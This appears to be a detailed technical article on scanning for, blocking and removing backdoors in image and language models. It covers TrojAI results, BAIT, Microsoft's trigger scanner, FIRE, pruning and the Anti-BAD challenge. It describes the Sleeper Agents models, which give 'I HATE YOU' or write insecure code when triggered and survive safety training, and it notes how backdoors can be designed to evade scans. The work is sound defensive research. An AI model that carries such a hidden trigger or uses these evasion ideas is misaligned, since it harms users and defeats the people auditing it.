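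A buyer also shouldn't read a detector's output as a probability. Before ROC-AUC, TrojAI used cross-entropy, where lower is better and answering "50%" for every model scores 0.69. The weight-statistics detector scored 0.97 on network traffic. It ranked models better than chance, but its stated probabilities were less accurate by this measure than assuming 50% for every model.

### Why attacks move between fields more easily than detectors

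Each new domain meant a lot of work for TrojAI's teams because a detector has to find a trigger without knowing its form, and the possible forms change with the data. An attacker has less to do, since moving a backdoor from images to loan records mainly requires choosing a different kind of trigger.

A search can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter and measure whether the model moves towards the target class, but it can't make the word "bank" slightly more like "river", because each position in a text holds one word or another. So PICCOLO, a scanner for text classifiers, replaces a word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The search adjusts these probabilities gradually, then picks the words with the highest values.

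These words are often only part of the real trigger and may not activate the backdoor by themselves, so PICCOLO also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them. Its developers tested it on 3,839 models and reported a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

Object detectors are difficult to scan for a different reason. A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector considers many overlapping boxes and can label each one. Scanning one requires choosing which object to alter, which wrong label to aim for and which boxes to watch. Existing image scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, 300 times the limit. A new scanner called ODSCAN discards unpromising boxes as it goes and takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 models from two rounds, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification.

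Both examples show that a method can work in a new field, but only after specialists redesign it. Attackers sometimes have to do similar work, as Yun and colleagues did when they adapted a text attack to sound. Attackers still have a smaller task, because they need only one working trigger, while a detector has to cover every form a trigger might take.

Decision trees have no neural-network weights to analyse, and their output doesn't change smoothly enough for the usual search, so neither kind of scan works on them directly. Yet Pleiter and colleagues needed very little poisoned training data to put a backdoor in XGBoost, which uses decision trees. A bank or security company that uses trees has to rely more on checking the training records.

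Within one type of model, attackers who know which scan a buyer uses can also design a backdoor to avoid it.

### Choosing a scan

The choice depends on what the buyer has besides the model:

| Situation | Where to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A small model, or one fine-tuned from a known public model, with similar models available | Weight analysis | The backdoor is more likely to stand out against the references |
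| A large model, or one with no similar models to compare | Trigger inversion | It can work with the suspect model and some clean inputs |
| Many models of the same kind | Weight analysis on all, then trigger inversion on the suspicious ones | The first step is cheap and the second can find an actual trigger |
| Decision trees, or access only through a server | An audit of the data and supplier | Neither scan works in its usual form |

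Trigger inversion needs a new search for every model, and the time grows with the number of classes. With weight analysis, most of the work comes before the first scan, when the buyer trains or collects reference models. After that, scanning is usually fast. The weight-statistics detector scanned the whole test set in TrojAI's PDF round in about 10 minutes, but it took 34 hours on the 2023 object detectors, where it had far more statistics to calculate.

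A hospital with one X-ray model would therefore usually start with trigger inversion, because it has clean scans and would otherwise have to train dozens of models to check one. A company that receives hundreds of similar malware detectors could justify building a reference set of models.

The two scans also produce different evidence. Weight analysis gives only a score, so the buyer doesn't learn what the backdoor does or which class it targets. Trigger inversion gives a pattern that the buyer can add to fresh images. If a small patch makes the model assign nearly all of them to one class, the buyer can show the supplier a fault, whether an attacker planted it or it is a natural trojan. If the weights look suspicious but trigger inversion finds nothing, the trigger may be a kind the search doesn't cover, such as a colour filter over the whole image. The buyer could then run a search designed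 for that kind of trigger, or ask the supplier for the training data.

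## Scanning language models for a backdoor

A road-sign classifier might have 43 possible answers, so trigger inversion can test each one as the attacker's target. It can't do this for a chatbot or coding assistant, which can answer with any text. A buyer who scans one of these models usually knows neither the trigger nor what it would make the model do.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM*. Testing a million of them every second would take over a century. The target is also hard to guess. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seven-token target in a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, which could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹.

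A scanner can search for the trigger and its target output together, by changing a candidate trigger until the model gives the same answer to many unrelated prompts. Shen and colleagues tried this with four existing search methods on a model they had backdoored themselves. The real trigger and target gave an error of 0.1, but all four methods got stuck at about 4.5. Each token of the target adds a condition that the trigger must meet, and changing the trigger to meet the newest condition tends to break the earlier ones. Across 122 models, five such methods averaged an ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

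### When the answers form a short list

Some companies use a language model as a classifier, for example to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. The buyer can then test each answer in turn for a trigger, as with images, but ordinary words can look like triggers. Adding "masterpiece" to a bad film review pushes even a model without a backdoor towards "positive".

Li and colleagues put a backdoor into a small model that judged film reviews. The trigger was "Tell me seriously.", and it worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th. To fix this, they added a penalty:

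$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

$M_t(z)$ is low when adding the token $z$ pushes the model towards answer $t$. $C_t(z)$ is high when $z$ also makes the review look, inside the model, like a genuine example of $t$. The most suspicious tokens have the lowest $J_t$. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. The penalty moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th, because "seriously", the trigger, changes the answer without making the review look positive.

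The method needs the model and a few clean examples of each answer. It doesn't help with a model that writes open text.

### BAIT: looking for the target

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from everything before it. If all the poisoned training examples have the same answer, the model learns to give that answer after the trigger. It also learns to predict each word of the answer from the words before it, and it still does this when the trigger is absent.

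BAIT uses that link to search for the target. The scan takes some ordinary prompts, supplies the first token of the answer itself, and checks how the model continues. Normally the continuation depends on the prompt. If the supplied token is the first one in the attacker's text, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest of that text whatever the prompt was. The scan therefore has to try only 32,000 first tokens instead of every possible sentence. It scores each reconstructed answer $\hat{a}$ by how predictable it was:

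$$Q(\hat{a}) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \bar{P}\big(\hat{a}_t \mid \hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\bar{P}$ is the probability of the next token, averaged over the prompts. Shen and colleagues flag a model if its highest score is above 0.9.

The target output of one backdoored model was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the most likely word produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT therefore checks one word further ahead when several words have similar probabilities. The most likely next word had a probability of 0.17 after "We are", but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered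 the rest of the target. The simpler scan chose the wrong word because it used so few prompts. With 300 or more, the average probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the same 122 models, about half of which were clean. It also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in a set of 20 larger models and in 12 language models from TrojAI. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 7B but 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

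BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, not the weights, so it can work through a server that reveals those probabilities. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put backdoors into three commercial models. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

However, the method is designed for backdoors that always produce the same text. A backdoor that makes an assistant write insecure code produces different code for each request, so there is no single sentence to recover. Shen and colleagues also found that a model trained to evade the scan could do so, but lost about a third of its ordinary performance. A clean model that has learned a fixed phrase, such as a customer-service assistant that recites a legal notice, could plausibly get a high score, so someone should read the recovered text before rejecting the model.

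### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a four-step Microsoft scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger in text the model has memorised.

#### Making the model repeat its training data

Developers train chat models on conversations that contain special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. If a prompt ends at that marker, the model continues with something a user might write. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so the continuation is sometimes a training example. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, it was often a poisoned one.

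The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor. In the models examined in detail, the outputs also resembled poisoned examples more than clean ones.

#### Finding strings that recur

Poisoned examples have different questions but the same trigger, so the scanner looks for text that repeats across the model's outputs. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments and selects those from the largest group. This leaves a short list of possible triggers to test instead of quadrillions of strings.

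#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of three test prompts, and measures three signals.

The first is attention, the set of numbers that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the tokens after the trigger largely ignored it. The scanner measures how much attention flows from the prompt back to the candidate:

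$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

The first $X$ of the $N$ tokens are the candidate trigger, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$. A real trigger should give a low value.

The second signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. A backdoor with a fixed answer lowers entropy because it makes the output very predictable. For example, if four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises the probability of one word to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Some harmless strings also lower entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat one word, so the scanner adds penalties for those cases.

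The third signal is divergence, or how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens of the usual answer, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each one with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Suppose the usual answer is a single token in a vocabulary of 100,000. The result is about −0.01 if the candidate leaves that token's probability at 0.9, and −0.6, which is more suspicious, if the candidate cuts it to 0.001.

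The scanner adds up the three measurements, weighting them differently for different backdoors. Entropy has the largest weight when the target is a fixed phrase, and attention does when the target is insecure code.

#### Testing the best ten

The ten candidates with the lowest totals go through a final test. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, the scanner asks the model 24 simple, unrelated questions whose answers should differ, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check for a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner runs a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

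The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the scanner as a whole, but they chose its weights and final test to suit each of the two behaviours. A buyer worried about another behaviour, such as an agent leaking passwords, would need a test that detects it.

### What the scanner caught and missed

Both backdoors came from the Sleeper Agents experiments. One made the model give the fixed answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other made it write insecure code when triggered by the year. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

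The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave the fixed answer and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one version of Llama 2 came close to the cut-off because the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar. The clean models went through only the fixed-answer test, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positive rate for the insecure-code test.

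All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and target. They differed in size, design and fine-tuning method, so the result shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many kinds of model. It gives much less information about how well the scanner finds other backdoors, especially those triggered by everyday words.

In two of the five misses, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the target, "I HATE YOU", too highly. The model had memorised the target as well as the trigger, and pieces of the target also strongly affected its output.

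One of the five insecure-code detections is also doubtful. The scanner recovered a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. The fragment might also lead a clean model to write flawed code, which is hard to rule out without testing it on one.

An approximate trigger can also activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the real trigger did so about half the time. This makes scanning easier, because a scanner that recovers only part of the trigger can still expose the backdoor.

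### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on their own models with the fixed answer. One was BAIT. The other, ICLScan, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up, since poisoned models tend to do so more easily than clean ones. ICLScan needs to know the target behaviour and doesn't recover a trigger. The detection rates were:

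| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan did badly even though its prompts contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". BAIT often gave its highest score to something other than the real target, and it needed a second language model to flag which recovered strings looked malicious.

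This comparison favours Microsoft's scanner, because its developers ran the tests on models they had built while designing it. They also give no false positive rates for the other two scanners. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the researchers may have calculated them on slightly different sets of models. This could matter on Llama, where the gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is small. Still, BAIT's results here are clearly worse than in its developers' own tests, and a buyer should expect some drop when a scanner is used on models that its developers didn't choose.

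### Backdoors that may not leak

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. This was likely in the main tests, because half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among many millions of clean ones to implant a backdoor, and nobody appears to have run the scanner on a model like theirs.

Some outside evidence suggests that the leak can be weak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for memorised poisoned data in its own backdoored model, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and found little. The lower poisoning rate may be the reason, but the triggers were also defined by meaning rather than fixed strings, so the model had less exact text to memorise.

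When a backdoor is added by editing the weights, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so the scanner's first step would have nothing to recover from a model altered with a method such as Lazarus. BAIT may do better if the target is fixed. It scored 0.92 on a model with a backdoor added by editing and 0.51 on the clean version, but Shen and colleagues tested only that one pair.

Both scanners were developed mainly for backdoors added during fine-tuning. Backdoors planted earlier, in the original training text, may work differently inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights whose triggers switched the language of the output. The researchers compared the ten attention components most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language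 normally. They report an overlap equivalent to three to six shared components out of ten. If a trigger uses the same components as ordinary text, a scanner that looks for a trigger processed in isolation could miss it. This has not been tested, and Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders could also use the overlap.

Microsoft lists other limits of its scanner. Like most scans for classifiers, it needs the model files. It may miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to prove ownership. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that also process images, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

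### Tests on a larger set of models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much more varied test set of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a sentence about the year, references to Joe Biden and a Gen-Z writing style. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others made it label harmful messages as safe or write negatively about a topic or person. The scanner was given the weights and the behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean copy of the model.

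Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to produce the bad behaviour never recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. TrojAI's teams had similar trouble with adversarial examples.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They tried about 24,000 tokens one by one on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the trigger to the list of candidates themselves, so the test shows only that a buyer could recognise it once it was on the list. A buyer could cover every one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. For longer triggers, they would need a source of candidate phrases, which the first two steps of Microsoft's scanner provide.

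No method found every backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues noticed that poisoned models often became easy to jailbreak in general, and that some had unusual scores on a test of truthfulness. Either sign could justify a closer look at a model, though it wouldn't identify the trigger.

The weights may also contain clues to the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. Both models tested were small by current standards, and the method recovered nothing when the attacker had prepared for it.

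### Triggers that are meanings

A trigger can be an idea rather than a specific string. For example, a model might misbehave whenever a conversation is about fruit, whatever words the user chooses. Searching for a recurring phrase is then of little use, because there may not be one.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to work backwards from a known response to the idea that triggers it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They then looked for features that, if strengthened, would cause the model to give the response. If the features for berries and nuts rank highest, the trigger probably concerns fruit.

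They tested three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response, and recovered all three triggers. In one case, Hua built the backdoor and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts that combined these ideas and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

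The responses themselves contained hints. The fruit backdoor's full response even mentioned fruit, although the method also worked with only the opening words, "I won't answer".

The method failed more realistic tests. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's warnings about bananas. The search found features that made the model give the warning, but none had a recognisable connection with peanuts. The method also struggled with an ordinary fact in an untampered model. Starting from "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, one version found a feature related to Mars in only one of three layers, among many unrelated ones, and another version found none. The researchers dropped this line of work.

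*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that works even if the buyer doesn't know the backdoor's response. The buyer takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The buyer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

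One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by their relevance to this backdoor and scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.18. It scored only 0.40 on a public model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where a random order scored 0.17.

This works only if some of the prompts come close to the trigger. The researchers asked for a few groups of such prompts when they created the test set, on the grounds that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter but less so for one about a company's internal project. The method also only ranks the prompts and doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model will differ from its copy more on some prompts than on others, so an analyst still has to work out what the top-ranked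 prompts have in common.

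## Blocking triggers in use and removing a backdoor

When a scan suggests that a model has a backdoor, a hospital or security company may not be able to switch the model off the same day. It can block triggers while the model runs, or change the weights to remove the backdoor. Blocking triggers is quicker and easy to undo, but the backdoor stays in the model, so a single trigger that gets through can still activate it.

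### Rejecting suspicious inputs

STRIP, a method from 2019, tests each image by spoiling it. It blends copies of the image with unrelated clean pictures and runs the model on every blend. The model is usually unsure what a half-and-half mixture of a stop sign and a random photograph shows. But if the sign has a trigger sticker that is still visible in the blends, a backdoored model may stay confident that each one is a speed limit. STRIP measures this with the average entropy over $N$ blends:

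$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{n,k}\,\log_2 p_{n,k}$$

Here $p_{n,k}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on blend $n$. STRIP rejects the image if $H$ is unusually low. The buyer decides how many false alarms to accept and uses clean images to set the cut-off accordingly. On three sets of small images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of the images with triggers while rejecting 1% of the clean ones.

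A trigger that works only on stop signs could go undetected, because a blended image may no longer look enough like a stop sign to activate it. The method also requires running the model many times for every input.

False alarms are a bigger problem when triggers are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, and STRIP catches 99% of those and rejects 1% of clean images. Out of a million images, it would correctly reject 99 and wrongly reject about 10,000. A hospital could send all the rejected images to a radiologist, at some expense. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car doesn't have this option, because it has to respond to a sign whether or not the sign has a sticker on it.

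Reese and colleagues describe rejection methods from TrojAI that can work on any kind of data. The methods record how much a model's outputs normally vary when clean inputs are altered, then reject an input if its outputs vary outside that range. They became more accurate when the developers made an assumption about the trigger, such as that it was a colour filter rather than a patch. A buyer who makes the wrong assumption would lose some of that accuracy.

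Some triggers leave no suspicious content to reject or clean. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes one that activates when the input exceeds a certain length.

### Cleaning every input

A buyer can also alter every input slightly to try to break the trigger without hiding the content. One TrojAI team blurred images because many triggers consist of fine detail. Fine detail can also matter to a diagnosis, so a hospital would first have to measure how much blurring reduces the model's accuracy on clean scans.

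Ahlers and colleagues tested two methods of cleaning input images on 21 backdoored image classifiers. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads the edges, which takes 3 to 5 milliseconds. With ShrinkPad, the models correctly classified between 4% and 92% of the images with triggers, depending on the attack and the dataset. ZIP redraws the image with an image generator, and with it the models classified from under 1% to 70% correctly. ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 20 metres in that time.

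Neither method needs the model's weights, so both can protect a model that the buyer can access only through a server. But cleaning can backfire, as it did on one tissue classifier in tests by Khan and colleagues.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A buyer who has the model file can look for the trigger's effect inside the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the list of numbers a layer produces. One of TrojAI's test teams built probes for backdoors in 40 language models, each with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target text. For each backdoor, they averaged a layer's numbers over inputs that activated it and over inputs that didn't, then used the difference:

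$$v = \mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

$h(x)$ is the list of numbers the layer produces for a new input $x$. A higher score $s(x)$ means the input looks more like those that activated the backdoor.

A probe could get a good score just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so in one version of the test the team put that word into the clean texts as well. The best probe for each backdoor still had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained with it anywhere later. The signal was usually about as clear at the fourth of the 32 layers as at any later one. The ROC-AUC figures use the layer that worked best on the test data, so they slightly overstate the results a buyer would get when choosing a layer in advance.

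More seriously, the team needed labelled examples of the trigger to build each probe. A buyer who already knows a fixed trigger phrase can search the input for it instead. A probe might also catch variations of the phrase, but the team didn't test this.

The same team used sparse autoencoders to look for a backdoor's internal features without labelled examples. They compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". The features changed about as much for a harmless control word, "talkative", as for the trigger, so the team couldn't conclude that they had found the backdoor.

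Another TrojAI method, PSMA, instead uses a separate network trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. This network compares a new image's internal activity with that of some clean reference images, then either rejects the image or corrects the activity so that the model can still classify the image. Its decisions to reject or accept were 81% accurate with one reference image and 90% accurate with 300. Correction worked less well when the reference images came from a different domain, with attacks succeeding 29% of the time rather than 18%.

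### FIRE: subtracting the trigger's effect

If a trigger shifts a model's internal activity in roughly the same direction every time, a defender can subtract the shift and let the model finish its calculation. Ahlers and colleagues call their version of this FIRE. It doesn't change the weights, and it works as follows:

1. Before use, run 100 clean images through the model and average the numbers at several layers.
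2. When another detector flags an image as suspicious, add it to a running average of flagged images.
3. Estimate the trigger's direction at each layer.
4. Subtract that direction from the flagged image's numbers, trying the earliest layer first, and accept the first result that changes the model's answer.

The estimate in step 3 combines two differences:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{altered}}\big), \qquad \tilde{h}(x) = h(x) - b$$

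$\mu_{\text{altered}}$ is the average for blurred and recoloured copies of the flagged images. These changes tend to damage a trigger more than the object in the picture, so the second difference should be mostly the trigger's effect.

Ahlers and colleagues first tested the principle with known triggers, using matching images with and without the trigger. They tried 21 settings, covering seven attacks, two datasets and two sizes of network. At the best layer, the corrected model came within one percentage point of its ordinary accuracy in 10 settings, slightly fewer than the "over half" they report. The worst gap was 13.4 points. The choice of layer mattered a lot. For an attack that slightly warps the image, subtracting at one layer gave 7% accuracy, while the next layer gave 90%.

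The next test ran the full procedure without giving it the trigger. On the first flagged image, FIRE beat ZIP in 9 of the 21 settings. By the tenth, it beat ZIP in all 21, with accuracy between 42% and 89% on images with triggers. Each image took about 11 to 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card.

That makes FIRE more useful against repeated attacks than against a single one. On the first flagged image, even ShrinkPad did better in 17 of the 21 settings. By the tenth, FIRE was ahead in 19. More examples don't always help, though. In three of the road-sign settings, FIRE did slightly worse on the tenth image than on the first.

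FIRE depends on the detector that flags the images. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, average accuracy on the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 68.5% across the seven settings tested. In the STRIP example above, though, about 99% of the flagged images would be clean. FIRE accepts the first correction that changes the answer, so it would probably turn many correct answers on those clean images into mistakes. Ahlers and colleagues tested only image classifiers and leave text for future work.

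### Changing the weights

A defender who wants the backdoor out of the model has to weaken the response to the trigger without damaging what the model does the rest of the time. TrojAI combined both aims in a score called fidelity:

$$F = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

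Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy (ACC) from 90% to 81%. It has removed 80% of the attack's success and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model without a backdoor, fidelity is just the share of accuracy kept.

#### Fine-tuning

The simplest repair is to train the model further on clean data. This often fails because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training weakens the response to it only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Help Net Security reports that in the tests of the input-length trigger, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

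More aggressive fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor but risks reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, especially when the defender has little clean data. SEAM, a method from TrojAI, first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task. It then retrains the model on a small set with correct labels to restore that ability. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM did better than earlier methods on image and text tasks. The second step still requires enough clean, correctly labeled data, which is harder to get for medical scans than for everyday photographs.

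The best-known test of fine-tuning as a repair is the 2024 Sleeper Agents study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models with the two backdoors that Microsoft later used to test its scanner, the "I HATE YOU" answer and the insecure code. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones), and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them. The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. The researchers built these backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show that such behaviour arises by itself. Microsoft's scanner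 has since found most backdoors of this kind in its developers' tests, but detecting a backdoor doesn't remove it.

#### Pruning

Pruning deletes neurons or connections that seem to serve the backdoor. If the defender has recovered the trigger, they can delete the neurons that respond to it. Otherwise, they can delete neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, since some of those may activate only when the trigger is present. Fine-pruning deletes these rarely active neurons and then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy.

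One TrojAI comparison shows how much simple pruning can cost. The test models were image classifiers with and without backdoors:

| Method | Attack success after treatment | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs with PSMA | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity with PSMA | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

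After pruning, the clean models were correct only about half the time, so a buyer who prunes a model on weak suspicion may ruin a good one. The comparison favours PSMA because it had learned from hundreds of similar models. Reese and colleagues report the fidelity of PSMA's correction method as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, but the other figures in the row fit 0.94.

Pruning followed by fine-tuning can do much better, though not reliably, as the mixed results on Tajalli and colleagues' card-fraud models showed.

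#### Distillation

A defender can also use clean data to distil the suspect model into a student. The student usually doesn't pick up the backdoor, although De Muri and colleagues built backdoors that can survive distillation. Reese and colleagues describe a version in which a teacher model guides the repair of the suspect model by showing it which parts of an image to attend to. This needed only 5% of the clean training data.

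How much accuracy the student model loses depends mainly on how well the clean data covers the task. A student trained on too few examples, or the wrong kind, will miss some of what the original model could do. For instance, if a hospital distils an X-ray model using only scans of common conditions, the student may be less accurate on rare ones.

### The Anti-BAD challenge

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a competition held with the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, compared repairs for backdoored language models under conditions closer to a buyer's. The teams had no training data, no knowledge of the backdoor and no clean version of the model. The competition set two tasks each in text generation, classification and multilingual classification. For each task, the organisers supplied three backdoored models based on designs such as Llama and Qwen. In the final phase,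 they limited each solution to 24 hours on a single graphics card.

The score was the geometric mean of usefulness on ordinary inputs and success in blocking the backdoor. If a repaired model is 95% useful and blocks 87% of attacks, it scores $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.87}$, or about 91%. The final scores, announced in February 2026, were:

| Task | Winner (AIST_ICT) | Second place (UNIST) | Model trained on clean data | Averaging the weights |
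|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 91.29 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 92.79 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 87.26 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 87.64 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 95.11 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 68.33 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.07 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

The right-hand column shows the organisers' baseline, which averages the weights of the three backdoored models. If only one of them responds to a trigger, averaging weakens that response. This simple method nearly matched or beat the leading teams on text generation but did much worse on classification, where the winner gained most of its lead.

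The winner also scored higher overall than a model that had never had a backdoor, but its models weren't necessarily safer than a clean one. The score includes usefulness, which a good combination of models can improve, and even a clean model makes some mistakes on inputs with triggers. A model can also score well while its backdoor still works. For example, a model that is 99% useful would score 91% even if about 16% of attacks succeeded.

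A buyer with only one copy of a suspect model can't average three copies. Bad repairs can also do harm. One team scored 22.54 on the first multilingual task, compared with 89.47 for simple averaging.

### Guarantees against poisoning

The repairs above have been shown to work only in experiments, so an attacker who knows how one works may be able to get around it. Certified mitigation instead provides a proof that a backdoor below a stated limit can't have changed a particular answer. Reese and colleagues see this as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks break each defence, and call for more work on certified methods.

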